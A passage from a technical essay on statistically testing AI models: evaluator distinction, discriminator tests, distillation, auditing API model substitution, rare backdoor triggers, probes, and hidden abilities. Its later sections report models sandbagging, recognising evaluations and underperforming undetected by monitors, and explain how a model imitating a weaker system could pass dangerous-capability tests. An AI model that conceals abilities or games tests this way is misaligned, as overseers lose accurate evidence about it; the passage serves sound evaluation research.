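Overlap between the wards makes the task cheaper. The tester draws one shared sample and, for each ward, weights every answer by how much more common its question is there than in the sample. The number of answers needed is then at most a constant times

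(1 + V) × log(m/δ)/ε²,

where V measures how far the wards' questions differ from the shared sample and δ is the probability that any estimate misses by more than ε. If no question is more than three times as common in any ward as in the sample, 1 + V is at most 3. For ten wards with no questions in common, it is 10.

The largest distinction found among several evaluators tends to be an overestimate, because chance partly determines which evaluator scores highest. Suppose a tester tries ten evaluators on a perfect copy, where the true distinction is zero, and each evaluator has its own 100 runs per arm and rates near one half. The apparent distinction averages 0.056 for each evaluator, but the largest of the ten averages 0.13. The tester can avoid this bias by picking the strongest evaluator on one set of runs and measuring its distinction on a fresh set. The new figure can still understate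 the supremum for the class.

To pass a model against all ten evaluators, the tester can require all ten intervals to lie within ε. The intervals do not need widening, because if any true distinction is ε or more, that evaluator's interval will seldom lie within ε. But if the runs are independent, a good model with a 90 per cent chance of passing each evaluator passes all ten only 35 per cent of the time. If the tester instead rejects a model whenever any evaluator finds a significant difference at the 5 per cent level, a perfect copy fails 40 per cent of the time.

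### Training an evaluator to find the difference

A tester can train a discriminator on labelled responses from both systems instead of designing evaluators by hand, then measure the discriminator's distinction on responses held out of training.

Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, turn this into a formal test for classifiers, which assign probabilities to a fixed set of labels. For each image with a known label, they draw a second label from the classifier's probabilities. They train a discriminator on part of the data to tell real labels from drawn ones. They then use the rest of the data to count how often it scores an example with a drawn label higher than one with a real label. If the discriminator can't tell them apart, this happens half the time.

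The separation is the highest success rate any discriminator could reach in such comparisons, minus one half. It is at least a quarter and at most half of the total variation distance. The test rejects the classifier if the data show that the separation exceeds a chosen tolerance.

Splitting the data wastes some of it, so Chen and Lei also divide it into five parts, train on four, score the fifth, and rotate until they have scored every part. They prove that this works if replacing one training example barely changes the discriminator. In simulations with 1,000 to 3,000 examples, both versions rejected a perfect classifier about 5 per cent of the time, as intended, and the rotating version was more likely to reject a badly wrong one. When only 5 of 200 features affected the label, a discriminator built to look for a few important features did best.

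A random forest and XGBoost both classified a standard set of handwritten digits with 95 per cent accuracy. With 60,000 evaluation images, Chen and Lei's 95 per cent lower bounds on the separation were 0.12 for the random forest and 0.014 for XGBoost. The random forest's bound implies a total variation distance of at least 0.24, so some evaluator would fail it at ε = 0.20 despite its accuracy.

Chen and Lei treat a smaller bound as the sign of a better classifier, but a weak discriminator also produces a small bound. Their discriminator was an XGBoost model, so it might have missed faults that it shared with the XGBoost classifier. Their null hypothesis is that the classifier is close to the truth, so failing to reject it is not the same as passing an equivalence test.

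### A distillation experiment

Hasan used trained discriminators to study distillation, in which a small student model trains on a larger teacher's responses. The teacher is the reference. The teachers were 3-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models, and the students were models from the same families with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters. Hasan used templates to write 5,000 prompts in ten categories, including coding, summaries and conflicting instructions. The students trained on the teachers' responses to 4,000 of these prompts, and the other 1,000 were for testing.

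Distillation brought the students' responses closer in meaning to the teachers'. On a scale where 1 means identical, Qwen's average similarity rose from 0.788 to 0.862 and Llama's from 0.814 to 0.874. Most of this gain came from a small amount of training data, with Qwen reaching 0.834 after training on 500 randomly chosen prompts. Choosing the prompts on which student and teacher disagreed most was not consistently better than choosing at random.

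Two kinds of discriminator, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, then classified each response as the student's or the teacher's, given the prompt and that response alone. The accuracies are averages over three training runs. Because the test sets were balanced, the distinction is twice the amount by which accuracy exceeds one half.

| Student | Discriminator | Accuracy before distillation | Accuracy after | Distinction before | Distinction after |
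|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | DistilBERT | 0.778 | 0.598 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Qwen | RoBERTa | 0.584 | 0.553 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Llama | DistilBERT | 0.649 | 0.545 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Llama | RoBERTa | 0.657 | 0.499 | 0.31 | 0.00 |

A tester using only RoBERTa would have estimated the original Qwen student's distinction at 0.17 instead of 0.56, and found the distilled Llama student indistinguishable from its teacher. Even DistilBERT's estimate of 0.09 for the Llama student isn't enough to pass at ε = 0.10, because with 1,000 responses per arm the confidence interval, which Hasan doesn't report, would run from roughly 0.05 to 0.13.

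An accuracy near one half can also mean that the discriminator learnt nothing. When Hasan broke down the results for the distilled students by category, 13 of the 20 accuracies were exactly 0.500, the score a discriminator gets by giving every response the same label.

Hasan's design includes a control for this kind of test, a discriminator that sees the prompt but not the response. Because teacher and student answer the same prompts, this discriminator should be right half the time, and a higher score would indicate a mistake in how the tester split or labelled the data. Hasan doesn't report the control's results.

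In a separate test on Qwen, a Llama model acted as judge: it compared the teacher's and the student's responses side by side and picked the one it classified as the teacher's. Hasan counted only the pairs on which it picked the same response in both orders of presentation. On these pairs, its guessing advantage fell from 0.158 before distillation to 0.081 afterwards.

The filter kept 64.4 per cent of pairs before distillation and 53.4 per cent afterwards. If we include the discarded pairs, on which the advantage is zero, distillation reduced the judge's overall advantage from 0.102 to 0.043. This is a 58 per cent reduction, compared with the 49 per cent that Hasan reports. The judge's remaining successes were mostly on prompts about style and format, reworded or misspelt prompts, technical questions and coding.

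### Checking which model an API serves

Many customers' programs send prompts to a provider's language models through an interface called an API. The provider can cut costs by secretly serving a cheaper model, or a quantized version of the promised one, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. *Are You Getting What You Pay For? (2025)* adds that a dishonest provider may recognise test questions and treat them differently, or mix responses from two models.

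In an audit of such a service, the advertised model is the reference. If its weights are public, the auditor can run it locally, so reference samples are easy to obtain. The whole audit is one interaction that ends in a verdict, however many requests it needs. The audit's distinction between an honest service and an altered one is its power minus its false-alarm rate.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the similarity of two responses from the same source with that of two responses from different sources. If we count only exact matches in the earlier example with "large" and "huge", two responses from the model that always returns "large" match every time. Two from the capability match half the time, and so does a pair with one from each. The statistic adds the two same-source rates and subtracts twice the cross-source rate, which gives 1 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5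 = 0.5. For a perfect copy, all three rates would be 0.5 and the statistic would be 0.

Long responses rarely match exactly, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two responses agree. With 25 prompts and about 10 responses to each, their test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against quantized and watermarked models, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the power gives a distinction of about 0.72. In the summer of 2024 they audited 31 commercial services for four Llama models, at less than $1 per audit, and found that 11 differed from the published models.

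Honest providers may run a model at different levels of precision, so Gao and colleagues flagged a service only if it differed from both of two accepted versions. This makes the test less likely to flag honest providers, but also less likely to catch dishonest ones.

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each of 100 ordinary prompts to the API only once, which makes the audit harder for a provider to recognise. They generate 100 responses to each prompt with a model they run locally, and rank the API's response among them by how unexpected its words are. If the API serves the same model, every rank is equally likely.

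Zhu and colleagues varied the share of responses from the substitute and averaged each test's power over all shares from zero to 100 per cent. Against a 4-bit version of Gemma, their test averaged 0.39, compared with 0.21 for the test by Gao and colleagues. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. On one live service, the test by Gao and colleagues raised an alarm every time because the service omitted a space at the start of each response. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, that test's power fell to 0.21.

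Providers also differ in sampling settings and hidden instructions, which they seldom document. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test that allows for these differences. It first adjusts for how random the whole batch of responses looks, then counts the responses that remain very unlikely under the advertised model. They set the alarm threshold high enough to cover 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. On 26 services that they classed as honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. When they left out configurations that penalise repetition, the rate for the model developer's own service rose to 26.9 per cent.

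The number of requests needed depends on how many responses come from the substitute. The table shows the audit's power when a provider mixes an older Qwen model into a service that advertises the newer one and responses are at most 30 tokens long.

| Share from the older model | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
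| 25% | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.96 |

Other substitutes were easier to detect. At a 10 per cent share and 200 requests, the power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. Mei and colleagues' adapted versions of the two earlier tests had no power on short responses once they had to tolerate the same legitimate configurations.

*Real Money, Fake Models (2026)* applies the test by Gao and colleagues to three unofficial providers and warns that passing it does not certify honest service, because the test checks equality only on the sampled responses. In one of Mei and colleagues' cases, the older Qwen model's responses came from its developer's own platform and were up to 400 tokens long. The audit's power in that case never exceeded 0.07, even with a 25 per cent share and 400 requests, so an auditor who treated the absence of an alarm as a pass would clear the service at least 93 per cent of the time.

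## What a passed or failed evaluation shows

People often overstate the result of comparing the interval with ε. A pass or a fail describes only how one evaluator's two acceptance rates compare. Any wider conclusion needs a further assumption, which the tester should state.

### A form of words for the result

Naming the capability and the evaluator isn't enough for a reader who wants to check or repeat the test. The reader also needs the number of rounds, ε, the number of runs and the interval. This form has a place for each:

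> The capability is *this distribution of queries and acceptable responses*. In each run, the evaluator sent *these queries* over *r* rounds and accepted if *this condition* held. It accepted *the model, with its version and settings,* in *a* per cent of *n* runs and *the reference* in *b* per cent of another *n*. The difference is *a − b*, with a 95 per cent interval from *L* to *U*. The model *passes, fails or gets no verdict* at ε = *this value*, which was chosen before the test.

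Take the vague claim "The model can do arithmetic". With invented figures, it becomes:

The capability is adding two whole numbers, each drawn at random from 0 to 1,048,575, and any response that gives the right total is acceptable. In each run, the evaluator asked for 20 such sums and accepted the system if all 20 totals were right. Over 1,000 runs with each system, it accepted version 2 of the model, working without a calculator, in 98 per cent of runs and a program that adds correctly in 100 per cent. The difference is −0.02 (95 per cent interval −0.029 to −0.011). The model passes at ε = 0.05, the threshold chosen before the test.

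The second version is much longer, but a reader can see from it that the test had no subtraction, fractions or word problems. It also shows that contamination could have had little effect, because a model can't have memorised many of the 1.1 trillion possible pairs.

The claim should include the version and settings because they determine which system the evaluator questioned. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, distinguishes the bare model from the deployed system, which includes the prompt template, the tools and the method of choosing each word. Changing any of these creates a different system, to which the old result may not apply. Wu and colleagues similarly recommend stating a guarantee's assumptions about the tasks it covers.

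### From one evaluator to others

Suppose the model in the example gets every sum wrong if either number has a single digit, such as 7 plus 5, and every other sum right. Only about one pair in 52,000 contains a single-digit number, so the evaluator's 20 questions include such a pair in about 0.04 per cent of runs. The evaluator's distinction is therefore about 0.0004, and the model passes easily. An evaluator that instead asks for one sum from a first-year schoolbook has a distinction of 1.

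A pass therefore doesn't carry over to an evaluator that uses different questions. If a test supports a pass against a whole class, the pass covers every evaluator and every smaller class within it. A model fails against a class if even one evaluator in it has a distinction above ε. The model therefore fails against any class that contains the schoolbook evaluator, however many of the other evaluators it would pass.

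If a second evaluator asks the same questions as the first and differs only in its rule for accepting, testers who kept their transcripts can apply the new rule to them without new runs. If the two rules disagree on 3 per cent of the model's transcripts and 2 per cent of the reference's, the two evaluators' distinctions differ by at most 0.05. An evaluator that asks different questions needs new responses, unless its questions overlap with the old ones.

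### From one mix of questions to another

When a tester draws questions at random from p(x), the error rate in the sample estimates the error rate over the whole mix of questions, including those that were never asked. Wu and colleagues point out that this inference requires no assumption about how the model works. The estimate applies to future questions only if they come from the same mix.

If two mixes of questions differ by t in total variation, the model's error rates on them differ by at most t. A model that errs on 2 per cent of questions at one hospital therefore errs on at most 7 per cent at another whose mix differs by 0.05. This guarantee is useless for very different mixes. Random pairs of large numbers and schoolbook sums have a total variation distance close to 1, so a low error rate on one puts almost no limit on the error rate on the other.

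When a tester estimates several wards' error rates from one shared sample, the bound on the number of answers grows in proportion to 1 + V and only logarithmically with the number of wards. V, which Wu and colleagues call the χ²-radius, measures how badly the best shared sample fits the wards.

Dividing a question's frequency in a ward by its frequency in the shared sample gives a ratio, which is then averaged over the ward's own questions. The largest of these ward averages is 1 + V, provided the tester has chosen the shared sample to make that largest average as small as possible.

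For example, each of ten wards might draw 80 per cent of its questions from a common stock and 20 per cent from a set that no other ward uses. The best shared sample takes about 56 per cent of its questions from the common stock and 4.4 per cent from each ward's own set. The common questions are then about 1.43 times as frequent in a ward as in the sample, and the ward's own questions about 4.5 times. The average is 0.8 × 1.43 + 0.2 × 4.5, or about 2.05. More or less overlap gives these values:

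| Share of each ward's questions from the common stock | 1 + V for ten wards |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 50% | 4.3 |
| 80% | 2.1 |
| 95% | 1.2 |
| 100% | 1 |

Ignoring the slowly growing logarithm, ten wards with 80 per cent in common need about twice as many answers as one ward, instead of ten times as many. Wu and colleagues prove that the dependence on V is unavoidable for evaluators that draw from a fixed shared sample, as long as no ward relies heavily on questions that are almost absent from that sample. They leave open whether the result holds without that condition. They also show that the logarithm can't be removed in general, even when V is at most 1 and the evaluator is adaptive.

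All this assumes that the tester knows how often every question occurs in every ward. The guarantee does not cover a new ward unless its questions are close to those of a ward included in the calculation.

### Rules that must hold for every input

When people say a calculator can add, they mean it gives the right total for any two numbers. A low average error rate doesn't establish this. If the model makes no mistakes in 98 per cent of runs of 20 random sums, it gets about one sum in 1,000 wrong. The model that passed at ε = 0.05 is therefore wrong on about a billion of the 1.1 trillion pairs.

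Wu and colleagues ask how many queries it takes to check a rule on every input, where the inputs are the 2ⁿ strings of n bits. In the arithmetic example, n = 40, because each of the two whole numbers from 0 to 1,048,575 takes 20 bits. Wu and colleagues prove that an evaluator with far fewer than 2ⁿ/M queries can't reliably tell a perfect model from one with M errors. For n = 40 and a million errors, 2ⁿ/M is about 1.1 million.

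The exact theorem concerns an evaluator that estimates how many inputs the model gets wrong. Let T be the number of queries. If

T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻²,

then no evaluator, adaptive or not, can come within M of the true number with probability at least 2/3 for every model in the class. For n = 40 and M = 1,000,000, the condition covers tests of up to about 137,000 queries.

In the proof, a fair coin toss decides which of two models the evaluator tests. One makes no errors, and the other is wrong only on a block of 2,000,001 consecutive inputs that starts at a random place. An evaluator with 137,000 queries misses this block with probability at least 3/4. When it does, it sees only correct responses from either model, so it gives the same estimate for both. No number is within a million of both 0 and 2,000,001, so that estimate is off by more than a million for at least one of the models. The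 evaluator therefore fails with probability at least 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, which is more than the permitted 1/3.

A faulty model of this kind can be very small, because it only has to check whether the input lies between two stored numbers and give a wrong answer if it does. This takes a number of logic gates proportional to n. An evaluator can therefore ask many more questions than there are bits in the model's description and still miss the fault.

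The arithmetic test used 1,000 runs of 20 sums, or 20,000 queries. If the only errors were in a randomly placed block of a million consecutive inputs, the test would find one with probability at most 20,000 × 1,000,000/2⁴⁰, or about 0.02. An evaluator that knew the errors were consecutive could be sure of finding one by spacing about 1.1 million queries evenly across the inputs. If the errors were scattered at random, it would need about 3.3 million random queries for a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

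A million errors among 1.1 trillion inputs is an error rate below one in a million, which is good enough for most household accounts. It isn't good enough if someone has claimed that the model never makes a mistake, or if an attacker can search for the bad inputs. The theorem is about the worst model in a class of logic circuits. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks but don't prove them.

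### Faults with a rare trigger

The same difficulty arises when a model behaves well until an input contains a particular trigger. Srivastava calculates how many random test queries a tester needs to find the trigger when it appears in a share p of them. Finding it takes 1/p queries on average, and ln(1/η)/p queries are enough to find it with probability at least 1 − η.

| Share of test queries with the trigger | Average queries to the first | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
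|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,996 | 4,606 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 46,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

The 95 per cent column applies the 3/n rule in reverse. After 3,000 clean responses, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the trigger appears in at most about one test query in 1,000, but has no evidence about how often it appears once people use the model.

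Choosing queries adaptively doesn't solve the problem in the worst case, because m adaptive queries still find a randomly placed trigger with probability at most m × p. If p is one in 1,000, an evaluator needs at least 950 queries for a 95 per cent chance of finding the trigger. Srivastava also shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can have triggers that any efficient black-box evaluator has only a negligible chance of finding, even if the triggers appear in every real use.

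### Knowing how the model works

These results assume that the response to one input gives no information about the response to another. If the tester knows of a connection between responses, a short test can support a very broad claim.

Wu and colleagues give the example of parity rules, which Talwar's self-corrector also relies on. Two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If the tester knows that the model follows some parity rule on every input, each random query has a 50% chance of exposing a wrong rule. A model with a wrong rule then has less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering twenty random queries correctly, regardless of how many possible inputs there are.

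Ordinary addition could work in a similar way. Someone who adds on paper goes column by column. Each column has two digits and perhaps a carried 1, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. If a model handled every column with the same fixed table, checking the table's 200 entries would be enough to verify its answers for all 1.1 trillion pairs.

The short test relies on the assumption that the model follows the rule everywhere, which right answers can't establish. A model that uses the table except when the first number is 618,034 passes the same 200 checks. Knowing how a language model was trained supports this assumption much less than knowing a calculator chip's circuit does.

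Access to a model's internals may provide the missing evidence. Srivastava considers a probe, a program that reads the model's internal state and reports whether a trigger is active. Suppose the probe raises an alarm on 90 per cent of triggered inputs and 5 per cent of ordinary ones. If a share s of real uses contains a trigger, the probe raises an alarm on a share

0.05 + (0.90 − 0.05) × s.

If alarms occur in 6.7 per cent of real uses, s is 0.017/0.85, or 2 per cent. The tester can estimate this without recognising any trigger from the model's responses.

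For this to work, the probe must be better than chance, the tester must know the probe's two alarm rates, and the sample must come from real use. The 90 per cent figure is hard to measure for an unknown trigger, because the tester needs inputs that contain it. A tester might plant triggers in a copy of the model and measure the rate there, but would have to assume that the real trigger looks similar inside the model.

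Mahran adds that a probe can miss a distinction that is present in a model's internal states. If the probe gives different readings for two inputs, the states for those inputs must differ. If it gives the same reading for both, the states may still differ in a way it doesn't detect, so matching readings prove that a distinction is absent only if the probe loses no information from the state it reads.

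### Behaviour and ability

A failed evaluation is strong evidence that the model didn't behave like the target capability under that evaluator, but it doesn't show whether the model could have.

A model that adds perfectly might write every total with commas, as in 1,048,576, while the checker accepts only digits. The checker then rejects every total of 1,000 or more, which is nearly all of them. The distinction is almost 1, and the fail is correct for the μ that the checker represents, but adding a line to the prompt asking for digits only would show that the model can add. Refusals, misread instructions and a recognisable style can produce a large distinction in the same way.

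A passed evaluation is stronger evidence about a model's ability than a failed one. If a model solves a hard problem it hasn't seen before, and a lucky guess is unlikely, it has the ability to solve that problem with the prompt and tools it was given. If it fails, the cause may be a lack of ability, the prompt, the tools or the number of attempts. To conclude that the model lacks the ability, the tester has to assume that the test brought out the best the model could do.

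### Tests meant to show that an ability is absent

In most evaluations the developer hopes the model will pass. When the capability is dangerous, such as breaking into a well-protected server, the developer hopes the model will fail, and these other explanations for a fail become a safety problem.

A model can do harm even if its distinction from experts is large. Suppose security experts break into a test server in 45 of 50 attempts and the model in 5 of 50. The difference in success rates is −0.80, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.92 to −0.68, so the model fails at any ε up to 0.68. But at its 10 per cent success rate, 22 independent attempts would give it a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, and a program can easily make 22 attempts.

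A better reference for this purpose is a system known to lack the capability. The tester then looks for a small distinction between the model and that system. If neither breaks in during 50 attempts, the model's success rate under these conditions is at most about 6 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, by the 3/n rule. This result assumes that the model didn't hold back.

#### A floor but no ceiling

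Mahran explains why tests of behaviour can't remove this assumption. The theory groups together the inputs that a system can't tell apart and calls the whole set of groups the system's partition. A system that tells more inputs apart has a finer partition. The theory's central assumption is that a system's response depends only on the input's group. Evaluators have partitions too, and they can't grade a difference they don't detect.

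One example uses worked solutions to a problem. Each solution has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed, so there are 20 kinds of solution. The evaluator reads only the final answer. It sends a solution into the box and accepts any reply that looks the same to it, meaning any solution with the same final answer. Mahran calls this an echo test.

Three systems take the test:

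- One reads both the answer and the reasoning. It always replies with a valid solution that has the right final answer, and passes on all 20.
- One reads only the final answer. It gives the same replies and also passes on all 20.
- One mistakes an 8 for a 3. It has to reply in the same way to solutions ending in 3 and in 8, so it fails on at least one of them.

Passing on all 20 solutions shows that a system can tell the ten answers apart. It doesn't show whether the system can also tell valid reasoning from flawed reasoning, because the first two systems give identical replies. A pass therefore shows some of what a system can distinguish but never rules out that it can distinguish more.

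The ability to distinguish inputs is necessary for competence but not sufficient. A system that treats two questions as the same will get at least one wrong if no response is right for both. But a program that copies its input back passes the echo test though it can do nothing else.

A fail doesn't provide the ceiling either, because a system that can tell the answers apart may still give wrong replies. Mahran proves that a system can exactly reproduce the behaviour of any other system whose partition is no finer than its own. If it does, every evaluator's distinction between the two is zero, however many questions the evaluator asks. In the server test, a capable model that copied the harmless system exactly would look just as harmless. A safety argument that uses only behaviour to show that an ability is absent therefore depends on the assumption that the model cooperates.

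In the example, the system that honestly confuses 3 with 8 fails the evaluation, while the system that conceals its reading of the reasoning passes. A fail therefore shouldn't be treated as a sign that the model is hiding something. Mahran suggests also testing any method for detecting concealment on honestly weak models, to see how often it wrongly flags them.

The theorem shows that exact imitation is possible, not that any model does it or could easily compute it. A model needs information about a weaker system's behavior to imitate it, and an evaluator that can detect finer differences may catch a mistake. The theory also assumes that partitions are exact and that the evaluator can try every input, but real tests meet neither condition. When replies are partly random, a system that can't distinguish two inputs can still pass on both by luck, with probability at most 1/4. Repeating each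 input m times reduces this to at most 1/4ᵐ.

#### Models that recognise a test

To hold back, a model needs some way to tell a test from ordinary use, and current models often mention in their written reasoning that they are being tested. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared six models' behaviour in a safety test and in similar real tasks, taken from anonymised logs of the programming tool Codex. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models mentioned an evaluation in their reasoning in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

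The test measured whether six models heeded warnings, and all of them did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The result may depend on what a model thought the test was for. Attempts succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when the model identified the right purpose in its reasoning, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when it took the test to be about resisting malicious instructions, which called for the opposite behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately, and that six models are a small sample.

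In this study the test made the models look less safe than they were in use. A test for a dangerous capability could make a model look safer than it is if the model recognised the test and performed below its ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without the monitors detecting it. This does not show that the model underperforms unprompted.

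#### Changing the model to find a hidden ability

The limit on behavioural tests applies to a fixed model, so testers can sometimes get round it by changing the model. Mahran discusses experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), who trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations often restored the hidden ability without the password.

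Tice and colleagues (2025) added random noise to models' weights, which normally makes a model worse. But when they told models to underperform, some amount of noise raised the score in each of the 17 combinations of model and benchmark. They think the noise probably disrupted the underperformance before it destroyed the models' ability.

If a score rises after either change, the tester has good evidence that the original score underestimated the model's ability. If it doesn't rise, the model may lack the ability, or the method may have failed to bring it out. Adding noise works only if it disrupts whatever hides the ability before it disrupts the ability itself. Mahran predicts a smaller rise on tasks that need more steps of processing inside the model.

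A report on a dangerous capability should therefore describe what the tester tried. The runs can support the claim "In 50 attempts with these prompts, these tools and this amount of further training, the model never broke into the server." To claim that the model can't break into servers, the tester must also assume that the model cooperated and have a reason to believe that better prompts or tools wouldn't help.

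### Ethical conduct and other uses

Murty and colleagues say that their definition doesn't measure whether a model responds ethically or responsibly. A model may match pharmacists on every dose question in a test and still tell a poisoner how much of a drug is lethal. If μ contains only correct doses, the lethal dose counts as a right answer. A tester can include refusals in μ for such requests, but a pass then covers only the requests that the evaluator sends.

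A pass does not cover uses outside the class of evaluators. Suppose a hospital's pharmacists use a model to answer questions about individual prescriptions, and the model passes an evaluation for that use at a very small ε. If a manager later asks the same model which drugs the hospital should stop buying, the evaluation does not show whether the answer is any good.
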